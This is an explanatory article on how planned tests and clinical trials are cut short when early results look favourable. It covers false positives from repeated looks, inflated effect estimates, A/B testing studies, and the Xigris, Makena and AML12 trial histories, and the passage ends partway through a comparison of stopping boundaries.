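# How planned evaluation periods are cut short when early results look good

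## What a planned test is for, and why good early results can mislead

Organizations that test a drug, a software update or an AI model often decide beforehand how long the test will run and what result they will require before going further. A drug company writes this down before it enrolls the first patient. A software company may keep an update on a small group of computers for a set number of days, and several AI developers publish the tests they intend to run before releasing a new model. Sometimes the early results look good, and the organization ends the test sooner than planned or lowers the requirement.

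Suppose an online retailer plans to show a new checkout page to half of its visitors and the old page to the other half for four weeks, then compare purchases. On the ninth day, the testing software labels the new page a "winner", so the team ends the test and gives everyone the new page. The team may have acted in good faith. The early result was favorable, and continuing the test would have meant showing half of the visitors what looked like the worse page for nineteen more days.

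The retailer's four-week plan is a *precommitted protocol*, a written plan in which an organization states, before anyone sees results, what it will test, for how long, and what result will allow it to take the next step. *Erosion* means weakening a requirement in the protocol because the results, or the past record, look good, without obtaining the evidence that the requirement called for. It takes four forms: shortening, skipping, substitution, and redefinition. The retailer shortened its test. Skipping means dropping a planned test, as the team would have done if it had planned a separate test on mobile phones and dropped it because the desktop figures were good. Substitution replaces the planned test with an easier one, such as counting clicks instead of purchases. Redefinition moves the threshold, as would have happened if the team had required 95% confidence but settled for 90% because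 the figure had reached 91% and was climbing.

### Cases that only look like erosion

Some plans allow an early stop. The textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives an ethical reason for this in medicine. Enough evidence to tell which treatment is better may arrive long before the planned end, and until the trial stops, some patients keep receiving the worse one. Trial organizers can therefore plan *interim looks*, which are analyses of the results before the end, and a *stopping boundary*, the level of evidence at which they may stop at such a look. A trial that stops there has followed its plan. The looks must be in the plan, however, and *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) recounts that McPherson, a British statistician, advised investigators as early as 1974 to write the number and timing of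 looks into the protocol.

*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) described a survey of 40 cancer trials. The organizers of 34 had specified the number of patients in advance, and 33 had analyzed results while the trial was still running. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none, so they had not agreed on what to do if early results looked good.

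An organization may also openly revise its plan for reasons unrelated to the results. The median trial in Pocock's survey enrolled 33 patients a year, and the median time needed to reach the target was more than four years. An organizer who openly cuts the target because too few patients are enrolling loses evidence, as the impatient retailer does, but good results played no part in the decision. In a clinical trial, the formal record of such a change is a *protocol amendment*. Outsiders will find the reason hard to check if the people who made the change had already seen interim results, which is an argument for keeping those results from anyone who can change the plan. Pocock also recommended "some secrecy", because investigators who keep seeing interim results may start to act on them.

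Simply breaking a testing rule is also different from cutting a test short because early results look good. An engineer who sends an update to every customer at once, by mistake or to meet a deadline, has broken the rule about starting with a small group, but has not argued that good results made the small group unnecessary. The record may not show which happened, because there may have been both a deadline and an encouraging result, and the people involved may mention only one.

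### Repeated looks

When no difference exists, a significance test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of showing one, which is called a false positive. That figure holds for a single test. If someone tests the data repeatedly as they accumulate and stops at the first significant result, the overall chance of a false positive rises above 5%, because each test is another opportunity for one.

Peter Armitage, McPherson and B. C. Rowe worked on this problem in a 1969 paper on repeated significance tests. Pocock gives the rates for two equally good treatments and evenly spaced looks, along with the stricter level that an investigator would have to use at each look to bring the overall rate back to 5%:

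| Looks at the data | Chance of a false positive when testing at 5% each time | Level per look that keeps the overall chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |

If the ten looks were ten separate experiments, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The real figure is lower because each look reuses all the earlier data, so a comparison that was not significant at the fourth look will usually still not be significant at the fifth. The rate still rises with more looks, to 25% at 20 and 32% at 50. A retailer who checks the dashboard once a day for four weeks takes 28 looks, which puts the rate between those two figures. With unlimited looks, a false positive is certain.

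Pocock also analyzed a real trial of two drug combinations for advanced non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, as if the organizers had planned five looks at the data. In January 1973, tumors had shrunk in 3 of 14 patients (21%) on the two-drug combination and 5 of 11 (45%) on the three-drug combination. By November, the rates were nearly equal, at 18 of 40 (45%) and 17 of 36 (47%). At the last look, in October 1974, they differed again, at 23 of 67 (34%) and 31 of 59 (53%). That difference is significant at the ordinary 5% level but not at the 1.58% level that five looks require, and Pocock called the three-drug combination's apparent advantage "interesting but inconclusive".

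Szucs (2016), in *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N*, notes that researchers often regard adding participants and testing again as a legitimate way to make a study more sensitive, and may not notice the error building up.

### Lucky highs

Early stopping also distorts the results of treatments that do work. An estimate from a half-finished test is the true effect plus some chance error, and the standard error measures how large that chance error typically is. Suppose that the true effect equals exactly 1 standard error at the time of the look, and that the organization stops only if the estimate comes out above 2. The estimate then follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so it exceeds 2 about 16% of the time. The average of the estimates that do exceed 2 is

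1 + φ(1) / (1 − Φ(1)) = 1 + 0.242 / 0.159 ≈ 2.5

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point under it. Among the tests that stop, then, the average estimate is two and a half times the truth. The tests that carry on have an average of about 0.7 at the same look, and all the tests together average 1, which is correct. Nobody measured anything badly. The stopping rule picked out the tests that had been lucky so far.

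The exaggeration shrinks as the true effect grows relative to the noise. When the true effect is 2 standard errors, the stopped tests show an average effect of about 2.8, which is 40% too high. When it is 3, they show an average of about 3.3, which is 10% too high. Early looks are riskier because the standard error falls with the square root of the sample size, so with a quarter of the data it is still twice its final value.

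Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, estimated its size by simulating a million trials of preventive drugs. They modeled the trials on a real one with 508 patients and based their assumptions about drug effects on the views of eight physicians and pharmacists, who expected half of new drugs to have no effect. Each simulated trial had one interim look, halfway through. About 47,000 trials crossed the stopping boundary. The true reduction in risk in these trials was roughly two thirds of the observed one, and the median overestimate was 14.9 percentage points. The median overestimate was 5.3 points in trials of the same type that ran to their planned end with no interim look and showed a significant benefit.

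Every early stop in that simulation obeyed a strict boundary of the kind statisticians recommend. So the estimated benefit can still be too high when a boundary keeps false positives under control, and making the boundary stricter helped little over the usual range. More data helped, but the overestimate fell below 5 points only once a trial had recorded about 250 events such as heart attacks or strokes, and the typical stopped trial had 72. Real *truncated trials*, which stopped before their planned end because the treatment appeared to work, exaggerated the benefit by a similar amount when compared with longer trials of the same question.

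However, the drug raised the risk it was supposed to lower in fewer than 1% of the stopped trials. On these assumptions, stopping early seldom makes a harmful drug look beneficial on the outcome the trial measures. It distorts the estimate of how large the benefit is, which matters most when doctors must weigh that benefit against side effects or cost.

### Harms that have not appeared yet

A benefit may show within days while a harm takes months. Suppose a harm takes 60 days on average to appear, and the delay follows an exponential distribution, the standard model for an event that is equally likely to occur on any day if it has not occurred already. The share of eventual harms that appear within the first *t* days of a test is then 1 − e^(−t/60), which is about 11% at 7 days, 39% at 30 days, and 95% at 180 days.

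These figures assume that the organization watches each person for the full period. If people join evenly over the seven days and the test ends for everyone on the seventh, the share drops from 11% to about 6%. A larger group partly makes up for this, since 11% of a large number of harms may still be enough to notice. But a larger group doesn't help if the harm always takes longer to appear than the test lasts, so a one-week test of any size will miss a fault that never shows before the thirtieth day.

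A short test that finds no cases of harm is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a harm affects each person independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* people is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, the highest rate compatible with the data at 95% confidence. This result is known as the rule of three. If a test of 3,000 people finds no cases, the data are still compatible with a rate of about 1 in 1,000. If the organization stops after the first 1,000 people, they are compatible with a rate of about 3 in 1,000.

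Combining the two calculations gives a higher limit on the rate of harm. If 1,000 people are each watched for seven days, and none shows a harm that takes 60 days on average to appear, the rule of three puts the rate of harm within seven days at no more than about 0.3%. But only 11% of the harms would have appeared by then, so the eventual rate could be as high as 0.3% divided by 0.11, or about 2.7% (27 of the 1,000 people). With 180 days of observation and still no cases, the limit would be about 0.32%.

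An organization cannot do this calculation in advance for harms it doesn't foresee, because nobody knows their average delay. A longer observation period covers more of the possible delays, and stopping early removes the time in which slower harms would have appeared. Liu and Garrison make the same point about truncated trials, which lose many patient-years of observation that would have helped researchers understand harms.

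### Evidence that people stop on good news

The arithmetic shows what happens if people stop a test when they like the results. Website testing is a good place to check whether they do, because the software records what the people running a test saw each day and what they did next.

*p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) studies 2,101 experiments started in April 2014 by customers of Optimizely, which sells website-testing software. An A/B test is a randomized comparison of two or more versions of a page, and p-hacking here means stopping the test because the significance figure has reached a desired level. Optimizely's dashboard showed that figure as a "chance to beat the baseline" and by default labeled a new version a winner at 95%. Customers could stop a test at any time and did not have to set an end date.

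A customer who stops at high confidence may have an innocent reason, since confidence in a real effect tends to rise as visitors accumulate. Berman and colleagues therefore compared days when confidence was just too low to round up to a number such as 90% with days when it was just high enough. The difference between an experiment at 89.4% and one at 89.6% is mostly luck, but the dashboard shows 89% for the first and 90% for the second. If customers stop much more often when it shows 90%, the displayed number is probably the cause.

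Berman and colleagues estimated that reaching 90% influenced the decision to stop for 57% of the customers whose experiments came close to that mark. *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, a December 2018 version of the paper, put the share at 73%. Stopping jumped at 90% and again at 95% when the new page was ahead, but when it was behind, the only jump came at 1%, where the dashboard gave it almost no chance of being better.

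Berman and colleagues estimated how this changed the false discovery rate, the share of significant results that reflect no real effect. They compared the results on the day each experiment ended with those from one day earlier, before the final figure could have prompted anyone to stop, and adjusted for the extra day's visitors. Among customers who p-hacked, the rate rose from 33% to 42%, or to 40% in the later version of the paper.

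The finding has several weaknesses. The study tested 15 widths for the zone around each mark. Even with a lenient 10% standard, the jump was statistically significant in only nine of them at the 90% mark and five at the 95% mark. The study analyzed clicks anywhere on the page, which may not have been the outcome each customer cared about. Impatience alone also does not easily explain why customers who saw large gains let their tests run longer than customers who saw small ones. Perhaps they distrusted a large gain, or perhaps those with a small gain wanted to stop before it disappeared. The data show people stopping in response to results, but because customers did not have to set an end date, the data do not show how many cut a planned test short.

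*False Discovery in A/B Testing* (Berman and Van den Bulte, 2022) examined 2,766 experiments and estimated that 18% to 25% of the results significant at the 5% level were false. It attributed this mainly to the fact that about 70% of the effects tested were truly zero, rather than to early stopping. When few new ideas work, a good share of the apparent successes will be flukes even if every test runs to its planned end, and stopping early increases that share.

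A later study of a different platform, *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing* (Miller and Hosanagar, 2025), analyzed 2,270 experiments by 242 firms. If firms stop as soon as a result becomes significant, final results should pile up just past the threshold. The study found "essentially no evidence" of this at any of several thresholds. An earlier version, *A meta-analytic investigation of p-hacking in e-commerce experimentation* (2020), shows that the platform encouraged early stopping. Once a result passed 95% confidence, the dashboard moved it from a "pending" section to an "actionable" one and changed its color. The earlier version also reports that the method would almost certainly have detected early stopping if firms had intended it in 30% of experiments, but would have done so only about three times in four at 20% and about one time in five at 10%.

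So the Optimizely result does not describe everyone who watches a test in progress. The 2020 version suggests several reasons why the results on the two platforms differed. Every firm on the second platform paid for the service, while Optimizely had a free tier for at least part of the period, and paying firms may know more statistics or take more care. Optimizely's default measure was also clicks, whereas firms on the second platform mostly measured purchases, and a firm that misreads a test's effect on purchases loses sales.

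## Xigris and Makena: drugs approved after trials that stopped early

Drug trials have stronger protections against impatience than website tests do. Organizers usually write the interim looks and the stopping boundary into the protocol. An independent *data monitoring committee*, which sees interim results that the company and the investigators do not, advises whether to continue. Even so, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Xigris, for severe sepsis, and Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent preterm birth, after trials that had stopped early for benefit. Both trials had followed their stopping rules, but later trials found no benefit from either drug.

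### The plan for Xigris, and two changes midway

Severe sepsis occurs when an infection sets off inflammation and clotting throughout the body and organs begin to fail. Around 2000, it killed 30% to 50% of patients. Xigris, whose generic name is drotrecogin alfa (activated), is a manufactured version of a human protein that limits clotting and inflammation. Expectations for any new sepsis drug were low. Trials usually tested whether a drug reduced deaths from any cause within 28 days, and *Lilly's sepsis success*, an article in the biotechnology trade publication BioCentury, describes how companies had failed that test for most of a decade.

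Eli Lilly, the manufacturer, sponsored a trial called PROWESS, which began in July 1998. *Efficacy and Safety of Recombinant Human Activated Protein C for Severe Sepsis* (Bernard, Vincent and colleagues, 2001) describes the plan to enroll 2,280 patients and give each a 96-hour infusion of either the drug or a placebo. The monitoring committee would look at the results after 760 patients and again after 1,520. The stopping boundary, of the O'Brien–Fleming type, required very strong evidence at an early look and less at each later one.

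The FDA's *Clinical Review* examines at length two changes that Lilly made during the trial. In June 1999 Lilly submitted a protocol amendment to exclude more of the patients who were likely to die within 28 days from something other than sepsis. The new exclusions covered organ transplant recipients, patients already close to death, and patients whose families did not want aggressive treatment. In August 1999 Lilly changed how it made the drug, using a new bank of cells.

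The amendment also changed the planned analysis. The original protocol had two primary objectives, to reduce deaths among all patients and to reduce deaths among those with low levels of the natural protein. The amended protocol made the second a secondary objective and replaced one of the patient characteristics for which the main analysis would adjust. The timing is evidence against calling these changes redefinition, because the amended protocol took effect before the first interim look, when no interim comparison of deaths could have prompted them. The change in adjustment also made little difference, since the p-value is 0.0085 with the original method and 0.005 with the amended one.

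At the second look, in June 2000, the difference in deaths crossed the boundary, and Lilly halted recruitment on the committee's recommendation. Enrollment had continued during the committee's analysis, so by then 1,690 patients had received an infusion, about three quarters of the planned number. Within 28 days, 24.7% of patients on Xigris had died, compared with 30.8% on placebo. Bernard and colleagues calculated that the drug would save one additional life for every 16 patients treated. Serious bleeding affected 3.5% of patients on the drug and 2.0% on placebo.

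### A benefit that appeared in the second half

Nearly all of the benefit came from patients who enrolled after the amendment:

| Patients | Deaths with Xigris | Deaths with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Original protocol | 102 of 360 (28%) | 109 of 360 (30%) |
| Amended protocol | 108 of 490 (22%) | 150 of 480 (31%) |
| Whole trial | 210 of 850 (25%) | 259 of 840 (31%) |

The death rate on placebo barely changed, while the rate on Xigris fell by six percentage points. If the drug had worked equally well throughout, chance alone would have produced a contrast at least this large between the two halves about 8% of the time.

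The FDA's reviewers looked for other causes, first checking whether the amendment had excluded patients whom the drug did not help. Under the original protocol, the trial had enrolled 81 patients who would not have qualified later. Among them, 14 of 41 died on Xigris and 17 of 40 on placebo, so the drug looked somewhat better in this small group than in the other early patients. The trial's patients with severe chronic illness, who became rarer because of the amendment, also appeared to benefit most, with 28% dying on the drug and 47% on placebo. Excluding such patients should therefore have made Xigris look worse.

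The manufacturing change was harder to rule out, because it came at almost the same time. Mortality was 29% among the 471 patients who received only the original product and 19% among the 355 who received only the new one. Laboratory tests found no difference between the two, though the reviewers noted that a molecule this complex might differ in ways the tests had missed. They reasoned that if the new product was better, Lilly should control its production carefully, but the FDA would have no reason to refuse approval.

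Lilly had also closed some trial sites and opened others. At 20 sites that closed before the amendment, patients on the drug had done worse than those on placebo, but those sites had only 52 patients. The effect looked stronger than average at 45 sites that joined later. The reviewers found no sign that anyone had chosen sites in a way that biased the result, and nearly all the closed sites had recruited poorly. They could not explain why the drug had done so much better in the second half of the trial.

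### A split vote and a narrow approval

BioCentury's *FDA questions on Lilly's Xigris* reports that the FDA accepted in its review documents that Lilly had shown the drug to be safe and effective, but still asked its outside advisers to consider the change in eligibility. In autumn 2001, the advisers voted 10 to 10 on whether the data supported approval. According to BioCentury's *FDA panel split on Xigris*, only eight of the votes in favor were firm. The advisers worried about the changes to the protocol and the product, and about how hard it would be to run another placebo-controlled trial once doctors could prescribe the drug.

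The FDA's reviewers also worried about the condition of the survivors. The drug increased survival at 28 days by six percentage points, but it increased the share of patients who had left the hospital by only one point. Most of the additional survivors were still in the hospital, about half of them in intensive care, and some might die there. The reviewers wrote that the 28-day figure might therefore overstate the benefit. Stopping the trial early did not cause this weakness, because the original protocol had set the endpoint at 28 days.

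Another problem was that the benefit depended on how sick patients were. Doctors measured this with the APACHE II score, where higher numbers mean a greater risk of death. Among the 817 patients who scored 25 or more, 31% died on Xigris and 44% on placebo. In the lowest quarter of scores, 15% died on Xigris (33 of 218) and 12% on placebo (26 of 215).

The FDA approved Xigris on November 21, 2001. *Drotrecogin alfa (activated)*, the agency's record of the decision, limits the drug's use to adults with severe sepsis and a high risk of death. This restriction kept the drug from the patients in whom PROWESS had shown no benefit, but it also meant that the evidence for the approved use came from about half of the patients in a single trial. The stopping boundary had controlled the false positive rate for the trial's main comparison, but not for results within a subgroup.

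### Three later trials

As a condition of approval, the FDA required Lilly to run a placebo-controlled trial, ADDRESS, in patients at lower risk of death. ADDRESS stopped early after its monitoring committee looked at results from 1,500 patients in February 2004 and recommended ending enrollment because the trial was unlikely to show a benefit, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). A trial in children also stopped for futility.

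ADDRESS also included some high-risk patients, who provided a small test of the approved use. *A meta-analysis of controlled trials of recombinant human activated protein C therapy* counts 324 patients with APACHE II scores of 25 or more, and their results leaned toward harm. The difference between the two trials in this group was larger than chance would easily explain.

Europe had authorized Xigris subject to annual review, and in 2007 the EMA concluded that there was enough doubt to justify a new placebo-controlled trial. Lilly funded the trial, called PROWESS-SHOCK. *Drotrecogin Alfa (Activated) in Adults with Septic Shock* (Ranieri, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) describes how the investigators recruited patients who needed drugs to keep their blood pressure up. Because doctors could already prescribe Xigris, the investigators had to seek out hospitals that did not regularly use it.

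The plan called for 1,500 patients, or more if fewer than 30% of the first 750 died within 28 days, since fewer deaths would make a benefit harder to detect. The rate was 27.6%, so the investigators raised the target to 1,696. This change did not weaken the evidence, because the protocol set the condition for it in advance, the condition used the combined death rate of both groups, and the change lengthened the trial.

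After 28 days, 26.4% of the patients on Xigris had died, compared with 24.2% of those on placebo. The relative risk was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.28, so the trial did not show harm, but it made a reduction as large as the 19% in PROWESS unlikely. Mortality at 90 days was also similar, and no planned subgroup benefited. Eli Lilly withdrew the drug worldwide on October 25, 2011, almost ten years after the FDA approved it. The company's *Lilly Announces Withdrawal of Xigris® Following Recent Clinical Trial Results* (2011) mentions no new safety findings and attributes the decision to the drug's failure to improve survival.

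### Why the result did not hold up

Ranieri and colleagues wrote that they could not explain why the two trials had different results. Differences between the patients may be the reason. Everyone in PROWESS-SHOCK had septic shock and 84% had at least three failing organs, while about 70% of patients in PROWESS had septic shock. But PROWESS had suggested that the drug helped the sickest patients most, so a sicker group should have shown a larger benefit.

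Better care is a more plausible explanation. Mortality on placebo was 24.2% in PROWESS-SHOCK, well below the 30.8% in PROWESS and the 35% that the later trial's designers had expected. *Anti-Infective Update*, a newsletter article on the withdrawal, suggests that treatment of sepsis had improved so much that Xigris could add nothing. If so, the drug may have worked in 1999 and become obsolete. But ADDRESS ended less than four years after PROWESS, which left little time for care to improve, and its high-risk patients did not appear to benefit either. That evidence is weak, though, because there were only 324 of these patients.

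A learning curve may also have contributed to the improvement during PROWESS. *Influence of enrollment sequence effect on observed outcomes* notes that the benefit was larger among the second and later patients at each site than among the first, perhaps because staff became better at following the protocol. A learning curve is a weaker explanation for the results of PROWESS-SHOCK, where a coordinating center confirmed every patient's eligibility before treatment.

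The remaining possible explanation is chance. The drug appeared to lower mortality by 6.1 percentage points in PROWESS and raise it by 2.1 points in PROWESS-SHOCK. If the true effect was the same in both trials, a gap that wide would arise less than 1% of the time. However, this calculation treats PROWESS as a trial picked at random. PROWESS stopped early, and the FDA approved the drug, because the result was good, and results selected that way are more likely than most to overstate the benefit by chance.

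Stopping PROWESS early probably didn't exaggerate the drug's benefit a great deal. The trial recorded 469 deaths, and in Liu and Garrison's simulation the exaggeration became small at about 250 events. But they modeled preventive drugs and warned that a "long-shot" treatment would need more events, and a sepsis drug was a long shot after a decade of failures. When they assumed that fewer drugs work, the median overestimate in a typical truncated trial rose from 14.9 to 23.9 percentage points.

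A simple calculation suggests that finishing PROWESS would probably have shrunk the apparent benefit of Xigris without erasing it, and would not have prevented the approval. Suppose Lilly had treated the remaining 590 patients, a quarter of the planned total, and the drug had made no difference to them, with 28% dying in each group. The completed trial would have shown mortality of 25.6% on Xigris and 30.1% on placebo, with a p-value of about 0.02. If those patients had instead died at the rates later seen in PROWESS-SHOCK, the p-value would have been about 0.03.

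The stopping rule and the FDA both required too little. The rule's boundary concerned only the overall difference in deaths at 28 days, so the benefit did not have to appear in both halves of the trial or last any longer. Ranieri and colleagues point out that later follow-up of the PROWESS patients found no significant reduction in mortality at three months. In 2001, doctors most needed a second trial in high-risk patients, but the FDA required a trial in the patients for whom it had not approved the drug.

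### Makena

Makena has a similar history. The drug is a synthetic form of the hormone progesterone, given as a weekly injection to women who had already had one preterm birth. Its main evidence came from a US trial led by the obstetrician Paul Meis, who published the results in 2003. Fewer women on the drug than on placebo gave birth before 37 weeks, and the difference crossed the planned boundary at an interim look. Enrollment stopped close to its target, so the trial fell short of its planned enrollment by fewer participants than PROWESS did.

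In 2011 the FDA granted Makena accelerated approval, which allows a company to sell a drug based on a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, provided that the company then confirms the benefit in a further trial. For Makena, the measure was birth before 37 weeks, and the company still had to confirm that the drug improved the babies' health.

The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, began recruiting in 2009 and reported its results in 2019. In the trial, Makena did not reduce preterm births or improve the health of newborns. The FDA's drug center proposed withdrawal in 2020, the manufacturer contested it, and the FDA withdrew approval in April 2023. By then, doctors had been able to prescribe Makena for twelve years, including more than three after the negative result. In 2022, Congress strengthened the FDA's powers over accelerated approvals.

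Defenders of the drug argued that PROLONG, the confirmatory trial, had tested it in the wrong women. Most participants lived outside the United States, and their risk of preterm birth was much lower than that of the women in the Meis trial. The objection is serious, and the problem is partly a result of early approval. US doctors were already prescribing the hormone, so few women at high risk had reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. However, the FDA found no convincing evidence of benefit in higher-risk groups within PROLONG. The unusually high rate of preterm birth on placebo in the Meis trial may also have made the hormone look better than it was.

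### How common the problem is

People remember these two reversals because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often early stopping misleads. In a series of studies called STOPIT, researchers set out to collect every truncated trial they could find. The first study, by Victor Montori and colleagues in 2005, found 143. *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit* (Briel, Lane and colleagues, 2009) summarizes its findings. The number of such trials had recently doubled, they often appeared in prominent medical journals, and many were published with too little information about why they had stopped. The benefits were often implausibly large, especially in trials that had recorded few events. The paper also cites a review of cancer trials in which almost 80% of the recent truncated trials were used to win regulatory approval.

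Liu and Garrison report that half of the 143 trials had recorded 66 or fewer events when they stopped, and that the median reduction in risk was 47%. In 28 trials, the organizers had not required stronger evidence at an interim look than at the end. Another 28 did not describe their monitoring methods or did not specify in advance a significance level for stopping. PROWESS had a strict stopping boundary and 469 deaths, so it was better protected than most of these trials against a misleading early result.

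To measure the exaggeration, Dirk Bassler and colleagues compared truncated trials with trials of the same question that had not stopped early. They published this second STOPIT study in 2010. Briel and colleagues describe the plan, which was to find published reviews of each question and examine every trial in them. A separate team would black out the results before reviewers judged whether a trial matched, so that they could not favor trials with disappointing findings.

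*Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial* (Prutsky, Domecq and colleagues, 2013) reports the outcome of a comparison between 91 trials stopped early and 424 matching trials, across 63 questions. The trials stopped early overestimated the benefit by about a third on average, whether or not they had used a statistical stopping rule. The overestimate was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events. For almost two thirds of the questions, the matching trials together did not demonstrate any benefit. Some of those treatments may still work, because a set of small trials can miss a modest effect.

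How much a trial overestimates a treatment's effect can depend more on the trial's size than on whether it stopped early. Liu and Garrison also simulated trials modeled on SPRINT, a study of blood pressure treatment with more than 9,000 participants. When these large trials stopped early, the median overestimate was 2.3 percentage points, less than half the figure for the smaller trials that ran to their planned end.

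### Whether pooling removes the bias

Some statisticians object that comparing truncated trials with the rest exaggerates how much the truncated trials overestimate a treatment's benefit. If trials stop when chance favors the treatment, the trials that continue will on average underestimate the benefit. The fair comparison would be with all trials of the same treatment, including the truncated ones, because the chance errors should then balance.

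The example from the previous section shows that this can work exactly. The true effect there was 1, about 16% of trials stopped with an average estimate of 2.5, and the other 84% continued with an average of 0.7. Suppose that the look came halfway through. The trials that continued then collected a second half of data, which averaged 1 because nothing had selected it, so their final average was about 0.86. They also ended up twice as large as the trials that stopped. Weighting each trial by its size gives a pooled average of

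(0.159 × 2.53 + 0.841 × 2 × 0.86) / (0.159 + 0.841 × 2) ≈ 1.0

which is correct. Anyone who left out the truncated trials would get 0.86, which is too low. A comparison like Bassler's therefore overstates the exaggeration to some extent, at least where the truncated trials are a small part of the evidence.

Trials that stopped early carry only about 9% of the total weight in this example. Briel and colleagues reply that in practice, such trials carried more than 40% of the weight in more than a third of the pooled analyses that included them. Prutsky and colleagues suggest one reason for this. Once a trial has stopped because a treatment seems to work, other researchers may consider it unethical to give anyone a placebo, or may fail to get funding, so the trials that would have balanced the lucky result never take place. Unpublished negative trials would have the same effect. Briel and colleagues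 planned to make the comparison both ways, but chose the trials that had not stopped early as their main standard.

Pooling the results of several trials eventually corrected the estimate for Xigris. In 2001 PROWESS was the only large trial, and its relative risk of death was 0.81. The meta-analysis that added ADDRESS found a relative risk of 0.92 (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.02). Adding PROWESS-SHOCK by the usual method, which gives more weight to more precise results, brings it to about 0.96 (0.88 to 1.05). Even this figure is approximate, because ADDRESS itself stopped early for futility, which tends to make a drug look less effective than it is. The correction was possible only because regulators in the United States and Europe had each demanded another trial.

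## The AML12 leukaemia trial: a committee that kept going

The monitoring committee of AML12, a British leukaemia trial, saw an apparent halving of deaths but let the trial continue, and by the end the benefit had disappeared. Two years after that decision, Eli Lilly stopped PROWESS when an apparent 19% reduction in the risk of death crossed the trial's stopping boundary.

The AML12 trial, supported by the UK Medical Research Council, compared treatments for acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive cancer of the blood and bone marrow. It recruited patients from December 1994 to May 2002, according to Cancer Research UK's *A trial looking at different types of chemotherapy for acute myeloid leukaemia*. Doctors treat this disease with several courses of chemotherapy, first to clear the leukemia and then to stop it from returning. They did not know how many courses were best, so one part of the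 trial randomly assigned patients to a total of four or five.

*Be sceptical about unexpected large apparent treatment effects* (Wheatley and Clayton, 2003) reports what the committee saw at its two reviews in 1998 and the trial's later results. The hazard ratio is the death rate with five courses divided by the death rate with four, so a ratio below 1 favors the fifth course.

| Analysis | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
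|---|---|---|---|
| First review, 1998 | 0.47 | 0.29 to 0.77 | 0.003 |
| Second review, 1998 | 0.55 | 0.38 to 0.80 | 0.002 |
| Later analysis of 1,078 patients | 1.09 | 0.87 to 1.37 | 0.4 |

The committee did not recommend closing the comparison at either review, mainly because its members thought the effect was too large to be clinically plausible. Every patient in the comparison was due to receive at least four courses, so for the effect to be real, one extra course would have had to prevent about half of the deaths that still occurred.

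Continuing the trial was a harder decision than it looks in hindsight. *The need to reform our assessment of evidence from clinical trials* contrasts AML12 with a trial in which people prayed for patients whose outcomes had already occurred, where nearly any doctor would reject a positive result. In AML12, more of an effective treatment might well help, so the committee had much more reason to doubt the size of the benefit than its direction.

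Leukaemia specialists had seen striking early results shrink before. *Chemotherapy of acute myeloid leukaemia in adults*, a report on an earlier Medical Research Council trial, cites a drug combination that first produced remission in 62% of patients. The same doctors later reported a rate of 42%.

### How the benefit disappeared

The second review reused all the deaths from the first, so its apparent confirmation of the earlier result was not independent. Confidence intervals narrow as information increases, so their widths can be used to separate the new evidence from the old. By this measure, the first review had about 22% of the information in the later analysis, and the second had about 37%. The deaths added between the two reviews give a hazard ratio of about 0.68 on their own, which is well short of statistical significance.

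The same method shows what must have happened after the second review. Hazard ratios combine on a logarithmic scale, so the later deaths had a hazard ratio *h* that satisfies

0.37 × ln(0.55) + 0.63 × ln(*h*) = ln(1.09)

which gives *h* ≈ 1.6. If the fifth course had simply made no difference from then on, the overall figure would have ended near 0.80. Instead, the later deaths went strongly against the fifth course.

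Wheatley and Clayton considered chance the most likely explanation, since investigations had found no clinical cause, such as a difference between early and late patients. Such a large swing in one direction and then the other would be unusual by chance, but people discuss AML12 partly because the reversal was so large. The same pattern would also appear if a fifth course postponed some deaths without preventing them. In either case, the 1998 figures were a poor guide to long-term survival. In *Attempts to optimize induction and consolidation treatment in acute myeloid leukemia*, which reported the trial's final results, Burnett, Hills and colleagues concluded that four courses were adequate and that a fifth might harm older patients.

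### What a monitoring committee can and cannot do

Grant, Altman and colleagues (2005), in *Issues in data monitoring and interim analysis of trials*, reviewed how data monitoring committees work. Most have three to eight members, usually doctors and statisticians who are independent of the trial. They suggest that each committee have a charter that sets out its role, its statistical approach and the recommendations it can make. In one trial they cite, it would have helped to decide early how absent members could vote and which body could reject the committee's advice.

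A committee meeting commonly has two parts. In the open session, investigators and sometimes the sponsor discuss matters such as recruitment and data quality. In the closed session, the committee looks at the results for each treatment. If it wants the trial to continue, it sends the organizers a brief note that doesn't reveal which treatment is ahead. Doctors who learn of a large early benefit may refuse to enroll more patients, and the trial then ends even if the committee wants it to continue.

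The committee normally advises, and the sponsor or a steering committee decides. Organizers seldom reject the advice, partly because they have not seen the data behind it. In a survey of North American research groups, only one of the 11 that replied knew of organizers overruling a committee's decision to stop or change a trial. But a committee cannot keep a trial open if the money runs out or too few patients join.

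Independent committees are not always skeptical either. In a US trial of steroids for sepsis in the 1980s, the treatment made no difference to deaths overall but appeared to cut them by 75% in a subgroup of 51 patients. The monitoring committee wanted to continue the trial to follow up this trend. A separate committee that oversaw the research program stopped it, noting that the subgroup result rested on only eight deaths. Two outside reviewers agreed with the decision.

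### Would a stopping boundary have ended AML12?

Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023) compare three common stopping boundaries in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*. The Pocock boundary, described earlier, uses the same significance level at every look. The Haybittle–Peto boundary requires a p-value below 0.001 at every look before the last, so the final test can use a level close to the usual 0.05. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary, the type used in PROWESS, is strictest at the first look.

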